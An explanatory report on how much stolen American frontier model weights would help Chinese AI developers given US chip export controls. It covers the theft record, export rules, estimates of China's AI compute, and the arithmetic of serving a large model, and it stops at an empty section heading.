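# How much stolen frontier model weights would help Chinese AI developers under US chip export controls

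## What would a thief obtain, and what do US chip controls restrict?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, American companies that develop many of these models, sell access to their leading models over the internet but keep the weights to themselves. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a trained model. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run such models. A single theft could give a Chinese company or state agency the weights of a leading American model, but not the chips needed to run it. The value of the theft therefore depends on computing power as well as the model's quality. People in the field call computing power "compute", which can mean either a stock of chips or a number of operations performed.

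### What weights are, and how chips use them

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, describes how weights are produced. Developers first design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that process the input, and write it as code. At that point the model's output is close to meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the output improves. The bureau considers the finished weights valuable intellectual property because basic architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, and reverse engineering them may be far easier than training new weights.

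Model weights are expensive to produce, but the file is small. American developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so consider a hypothetical model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be transferred in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Running the model takes more hardware, because the weights have to sit in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached to the chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so thirteen would just hold the weights, with very little memory left for the computation itself. AI hardware is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", which express other chips as multiples of one H100.

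Pre-training has traditionally taken most of the chip time used to develop a new model. In this first stage, the model learns from general data to predict the next token (a short word or part of one). Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A standard approximation is that each token takes six FLOP for every weight in use, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Suppose the invented model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, and that it uses 100 billion of its trillion weights at a time. Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens would then take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 35 days on ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

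Post-training turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. Engineers first train the model on worked examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning uses chips both to generate the attempts and to adjust the weights.

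Inference means running the trained model to produce output. It takes only the two FLOP per active weight for each token, or 200 billion FLOP per token in the example, so the whole pre-training run takes as much arithmetic as 60 trillion tokens of inference. This comparison is rough because memory speed often limits inference before arithmetic does. A thief avoids the expense of pre-training and post-training but still has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Inference costs the thief at least as much as it costs the owner if the thief has worse chips or software.

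### What the file leaves out

Someone with the weights has a working model. The stored arrays also show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. But much of what a developer relies on is not in the file.

| Missing from the weights | What it is for | What a thief might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Repeating or extending the training | Its own data |
| Training code | Keeping thousands of chips at work on one run | Its own code, adapted to the stolen architecture |
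| Reinforcement-learning environments | Setting tasks and scoring attempts in post-training | Its own environments |
| Serving software | Splitting the model across chips and handling many users at once | Open-source software, adapted |
| Tools around the model | Search, code execution, and the program that lets the model act as an agent | Its own or open-source tools |

The file also lacks most of the developer's algorithmic insights (knowledge of how to train and run models well), which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Earlier checkpoints, the saved copies from which training can continue, are stored in separate files. The value of the theft therefore depends on what the thief already has. A Chinese company that trains large models has some version of everything in the right-hand column, but an intelligence agency without an AI laboratory would need access to someone else's.

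An intruder who reaches the weights may well reach the code repository too, and an insider could take knowledge out without copying anything. Weights, code and data together would be worth much more than the weights alone. From here on, "stolen weights" means only the weights, and any wider theft is described separately.

### The public record on theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and no Chinese theft appears to have been publicly confirmed since. Thefts could still have occurred without becoming public. A company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and keep quiet, and a state that held the weights would have strong reasons to hide it.

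On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illicit access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. These details come from Reuters's own machine translation of its report into French, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, which adds that only a few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. Khanna wrote that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could wipe out the American lead in AI at a click, a warning that went much further than the record.

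Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies on 29 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes from the letter to Amazon, in which they asked how many Chinese nationals the company employs and how many of them have direct or indirect privileged access to weights. These questions show what worries the senators but are not evidence that anyone has taken anything.

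The record is much fuller for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, doing this with American models, according to Alper. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Such distillation requires only a customer's access to the model, and the weights never leave the owner's servers. The committee's report also has a classified annex, so some of what Congress has learned about Chinese AI is not public.

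### The chip rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released the first controls on advanced AI chips, together with controls on the equipment for making them. The bureau later said it had wanted to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI on their own. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose slower links between chips kept it outside the limits. On 17 October 2023 the bureau released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended the 2022 rule and changed its technical limits. Nvidia told its investors that the new limits covered the H800.

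Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it suits inference much better than training. Inference is what a holder of stolen weights would need first. Nvidia said in April 2025 that the government now required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July that officials had promised to grant such licences.

US export rules also covered model weights from January 2025 to November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced this control. The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with the aim that companies would store them abroad only under strict security. One stated reason was the risk of theft, since advanced models sent abroad, even to an ally, are more likely to end up with a country of concern. Companies had until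 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The control might have made some thefts harder by keeping weights out of poorly guarded data centres, but it could not have affected weights already stolen, because it bound only people who apply for licences.

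Then came a partial opening. Until January 2026 the bureau presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the Nvidia H200 to China. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, it moved to case-by-case review for the H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance. The conditions are considerable:

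- For any one product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The seller must certify that American buyers will suffer no delay.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and several other countries.

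More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal. So do sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell such items to any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Exporters had begun to wonder whether this requirement had lapsed when the bureau said it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The guidance also let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they had until further notice.

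Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, reverses that position. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to a significant volume of computing power. The bureau cited both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control, so the rule is also relevant to a thief who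 only wants to use the model.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so this control does not cover smaller rentals. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The bureau now contends that its 2023 rule already barred the older rentals, but Morrison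 Foerster calls that claim contestable.

The November rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control-list entry for model weights.

These chip controls all limit the supply of chips that Chinese companies can buy, rent or make. They do little to control which model runs on a chip that is already in China. A company there could replace its own model with a stolen one overnight, using the same chips.

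### The thief's own best model as the test

A Chinese thief would already have access to capable domestic models, although Khanna's warning equates the weights with the lead. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, and the House Homeland Security Committee attributes their spread in the American economy partly to their near-frontier performance. A stolen model would therefore add very little for tasks such as summarising documents or writing routine code, which the domestic models already do.

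The value of the stolen weights therefore depends on what the thief could do with them that it could not do with its own best model and its own chips. Suppose a company whose own model has 50 billion active weights steals the invented model, which has 100 billion. By the arithmetic above, each token from the stolen model takes twice as many operations, so the same chips produce about half as many tokens. The company gains if the better answers are worth more to it than the lost output. They might be worth a great deal more if the company wants to find a flaw in an adversary's software and only the stolen model can find it, but they might be worth less than the lost output if the company runs a free chatbot with a hundred million users.

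## How much AI computing power can Chinese developers use?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese developers could use perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Of the 2.8 million, it estimates that about 1.8 million were in China and that Chinese companies rented the rest abroad. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a proper count, and most of the uncertainty comes from the smuggled and rented chips.

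### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk added up the chips from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figures for smuggling and rental come from Monte Carlo simulations, which pick a value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculate the total, and repeat this many thousands of times to show how much the totals vary. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino separately estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

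Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that Chinese-owned chips provide just over 5% of the world's AI compute. This is lower than ChinaTalk's "about an eighth" mostly because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world total, and the million rented chips that ChinaTalk counts would add roughly another 5%. Including both brings the total to about 13%, close to ChinaTalk's share. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, as listed in its *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026.

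A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). An H100 peaks at about one petaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech's figure is also for peak 16-bit performance, which is unclear, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside the country.

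All these H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but match at least 1.5 million H100s when memory speed is the limit. The headline total therefore understates the useful hardware available to a thief who only wanted to run a stolen model.

### Legal imports

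Nearly half of the legally imported compute is in H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025. Most of the rest is in A100s bought before October 2022 and the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold over the following year. ChinaTalk is more confident in its estimate for this category than for any other because the sellers are public companies, though it doesn't subtract chips that have since burned out.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early study of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip with about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so his central estimate is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected about 60% of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei's Ascend chips, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.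 He did not count rented chips.

The H200 assumption has held up poorly so far. His 60% comes to about 480,000 H200s, since an H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. On 5 November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China on a large scale, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026), citing Reuters. Washington had already allowed the exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed products to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026).

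The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China from January to June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). IDC did not break the figure down by model or say whether it includes smuggled chips, so we can't tell from it how many H200s reached China.

Grunewald's forecast for Huawei also seems to have been too low. A quarter of his total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make more than four times that in 2026. The year's total could still fall within his range, with Huawei's Ascend chips replacing the H200s.

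### Chinese chips and the memory shortage

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with about 70,000. According to IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and took 28% of the Chinese market, compared with Nvidia's 34%.

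This is still very little compared with Nvidia's worldwide output. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the gap as a factor of roughly 25, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic as an Nvidia chip.

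The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI chip package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of HBM beside them. Each stack consists of memory dies piled on top of one another and is connected to the logic by thousands of very fine wires. While a model generates an answer, the chip has to read weights from memory repeatedly, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Huawei could therefore have plenty of logic dies and still be unable to finish its best chips for lack of HBM.

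Until late 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM from South Korea. They stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share this year. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much depends on memory from elsewhere:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM |
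| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, spared by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and logic, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that processes the user's input, because that stage needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than generating the answer.

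China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production fast, but Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei would then be making about a million H100-equivalents a year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM on top of the Chinese supply, its 2028 output would still be 11% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI considers smuggling that much, worth over $40 billion, implausible. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei with Chinese HBM alone are somewhat higher when it compares memory speed instead of arithmetic, at 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

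Even with more memory, Huawei would still be held back by low chip yields. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's logic dies in China, gets working chips from an estimated 26% of its 7-nanometre output, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, according to figures relayed by Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's chips are therefore probably less useful than their H100-equivalent count suggests, especially for training.

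### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips using evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations covering chips worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced these figures because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some chips may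 never have reached China. It then increased them to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, and this guess accounts for much of the range in its estimate.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each one probably sells. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from its export-side estimate. The export-side estimate rests mainly on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and the China-side one on press reporting about sellers, so their rough agreement makes both somewhat more credible. However, each also depends on guesses about unobserved trade.

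ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower because ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips, 378,000 against Epoch AI's 466,000, and assumes they are less powerful on average. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, each with about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to news of individual cases. The Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

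Trade statistics have since provided some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Chips made abroad through proxies

In 2024 Huawei got logic dies from TSMC by ordering through a Chinese company called Sophgo, although American rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a 2025 RAND commentary, estimates that Huawei got about 3 million dies, enough for the equivalent of a million H100s. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives a lower figure of over 2 million dies.

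The totals above already include this compute, because the dies went into Ascends that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so "domestic" compute here includes chips designed in China but partly made abroad. Much of the Chinese-designed compute now in use came from a supply that Huawei cannot count on getting again. *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100* (Hart, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rules also limit Chinese chip designers at TSMC to 16-nanometre and older processes.

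### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate starts with known projects, the biggest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It then adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia and for data centres elsewhere, and applies a multiplier to account for rentals that nobody has found. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

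Rented capacity was growing quickly until recently. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, cites an October 2026 forecast that it would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US rule requiring licences for large rentals came the following month. According to Reuters reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027, but is now considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, but none of the three has settled on an amount because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

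Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but most of the data in a training run moves between chips in the same building, and the engineers can work from far away. The bigger problem for a thief is that the stolen weights would have to be stored on someone else's machines, in some cases an American company's. If the thief wants to keep the theft secret, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are therefore a better estimate of the usable computing power than the full 2.8 million.

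### What one developer can gather in one place

No single developer has all of China's AI computing power. This matters a great deal for training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and normally need to be on one site with fast links between them. It matters less for inference, because each copy of the model needs only its own group of chips, and the groups can be in different cities.

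The largest sites give an idea of how much computing power one company can gather. A data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, which may belong to ByteDance, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 388,000 in late 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000. That is 7% of the total at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore hold nearly 1.2 million, about two-thirds as much compute as ChinaTalk found in all of China a year earlier.

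TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia. These chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and account for half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

The rest of China's chips are more scattered. Blablová and Rahman write that dozens of developers split the domestic supply, and that Huawei's published training runs used only several thousand Ascends each. Many smuggled chips also arrive in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

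Still, a smaller national total can support a large project. Grunewald estimated that his 320,000 B300-equivalents could simultaneously train about six models on the scale of Grok 4, xAI's leading model of mid-2025. Each would use about 130,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Ulanqab already nominally has. In practice, Huawei's software would slow the training run, and leading American models have advanced since Grok 4.

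RAND's commentary mainly argues that China can put enough chips into a few priority projects to compete on model quality, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China's smaller total supply of compute still restricts how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them, it says. RAND expected the controls to constrain individual projects more as training runs grew, since matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs.

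The commentary puts US compute at roughly ten times China's, but its own chart shows 77% of the world total for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of a little over six. Epoch AI's shares, which are based on customs data, give a ratio of about seven. The commentary's argument holds at any of these ratios, and it matters for theft because stolen weights would spare a Chinese company a frontier training run, the activity a chip shortage does least to prevent, but would not add to its capacity to deploy models.

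### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls have handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. On this view, Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips buy from domestic suppliers instead and do engineering work that makes those suppliers' products usable. Recent events give this some support. Huawei's shipments have grown, budgets are moving to Chinese suppliers, and on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950s, so other companies can adopt it. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing, as developers short of compute push Ascends to their limits, expose faults in the software, and help Huawei to fix them and design better chips.

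By contrast, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that US chip export controls should stay. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending mostly on how many chips China bought.

The dispute depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or the means to make more chips, and for now they seem to lack the means. Huawei is short of memory, and SMIC can expand only slowly because the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, so Tencent's extra billions cannot buy many more Ascend chips next year. Chinese cloud companies are expected to slow their total AI investment, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Replacing all the rented capacity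 would take Huawei more than a year of production at the 2026 rate.

Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, because guaranteed customers make it easier to finance new factories and give engineers a reason to improve the software. But Beijing would probably provide many of those customers anyway. It requires companies to seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and its regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to twenty times this year's output but still less than Nvidia makes now.

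## Could a thief serve a stolen model to millions of users?

A thief with about 100,000 spare H100-equivalents could probably serve a stolen frontier model to tens of millions of people who use it lightly as a chatbot. The same chips would support only about half a million people who keep it working on programming tasks for hours a day. The largest Chinese companies could find that many chips, which make up about 6% of the compute inside China, but most developers could not. The user estimates depend on the size of the model and how efficiently the thief runs it.

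### How chips produce an answer

An operator first loads a full copy of the weights into the high-bandwidth memory of a group of chips. Each chip holds part of the model, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results many times for every token.

When a user sends a prompt, the model processes it before writing anything. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them together. They fetch a block of weights from memory and apply it to all these tokens before fetching the next, so they spend most of their time on arithmetic. They also store some intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid processing the token again. The cache takes up memory for as long as the conversation lasts.

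Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before it. Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights per token, at one byte each. To write one token for one user, an H100 would have to fetch 200 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 60 milliseconds at its memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic would take 0.4 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Splitting the model across many chips speeds up both the fetching and the arithmetic but leaves the ratio between them the same, so the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

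Operators reduce this waste by generating text for many users at once, so that each weight they fetch serves the whole batch. But every conversation needs its own key-value cache, and larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. When prompts grew from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, each chip could handle 96 conversations instead of 128, and its output fell by 29%. When the team required text to be generated more than three times as fast for each user, the batch shrank to 8 conversations and the chip's output fell by another 72%.

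### A worked example

The trillion-weight model used earlier to explain the arithmetic is probably too small to represent a current American model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. This section therefore assumes that the stolen model has 5 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and uses 200 billion per token. Nobody outside the American companies knows how close these figures are to the real ones.

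The weights alone would fill 53 Nvidia H20s, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, 53 would be too few, because they would have only 88 gigabytes left for all the users' conversations. They would also be too slow. In a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all 5 terabytes of weights at every step. At about 4 terabytes per second each, 53 H20s would take 24 milliseconds to do this, which limits each user to about 42 tokens per second even without other delays. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, even though fewer than 20 H20s could hold its weights, most of which are stored in four bits. A larger group also serves more users, so the extra chips aren't wasted.

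Generating each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, two for every weight in use. At its full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an H100 could generate 2,500 tokens per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for memory and other chips. We assume it achieves 5 to 20% of its peak speed. The table shows the result for 100,000 H100-equivalents running this model or one three times as large. A "stream" is one answer being generated at 50 tokens per second.

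| | Example model | Three times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 200 billion | 600 billion |
| 96 GB chips needed to hold one copy | 53 | 157 |
| FLOP per token | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| Tokens per second per H100 | 125 to 500 | 42 to 167 |
| Streams on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000 to 1 million | 83,000 to 333,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of reading prompts.

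### Comparison with published figures

DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so the example model needs 5.4 times as much arithmetic. The last column below shows the speeds that Zuo and colleagues report, divided by 5.4. They measured the Ascend speeds and took the Nvidia speeds from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program.

| Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip, DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens per second per chip, example model |
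|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 20 | 1,850 | 342 |
| Nvidia H100 | 18 | 2,172 | 402 |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 1,943 | 359 |
| Ascend 910C | 41 | 974 | 180 |
| Ascend 910C | 67 | 538 | 100 |

At about 20 tokens per second for each user, all three chips fall in the upper half of the assumed range. At 50 tokens per second for each user, each Ascend would generate between 100 and 180 tokens per second in total. An Ascend has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed, so enough Ascends to equal 100,000 H100s would support roughly 260,000 to 470,000 streams. A million streams at 50 tokens per second therefore looks too optimistic for Ascends. An operator could still reach about two million streams on H100s by giving each user only 18 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read but slow for a model that generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

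Huawei has an interest in reporting good results. Its figures and the H100 figure both assume that the model guesses one extra token at each step and is right 70% of the time. Dividing by 5.4 ignores the extra communication that a larger model needs. But Huawei's software has improved. A second Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second for each user, though under somewhat different conditions.

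Reading prompts uses up a large share of the chips. In the first Huawei test, 160 chips wrote answers while another 96 only read prompts, each processing about 5,700 tokens per second. If a typical request has 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, reading takes about half of the chip time at the speeds assumed here, which leaves about 150,000 to 200,000 streams. Operators can recover some of the lost capacity by saving the key-value cache and reusing it when a user sends the same text again. DeepSeek reported that it could skip 56% of its prompt tokens this way.

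The number of people the service could handle depends on how many tokens each one uses. It could handle 40 to 60 million people a day if each receives 5,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning, but only 400,000 to 600,000 if each runs a coding agent that writes 500,000 tokens a day. Both estimates assume that average demand is a third of peak demand.

At full load, the hypothetical service would process 6 to 8 trillion tokens a day, including prompts. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid products handle a similar amount, 3 to 10 trillion. He finds that about 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly carry that traffic. The chip count comes from a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, or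 around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical service would need about ten times as much compute, mainly because DeepSeek's models are much smaller. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which handles an estimated 70% of the company's agent traffic, has only 284 billion weights in total.

### Moving the model to Huawei chips

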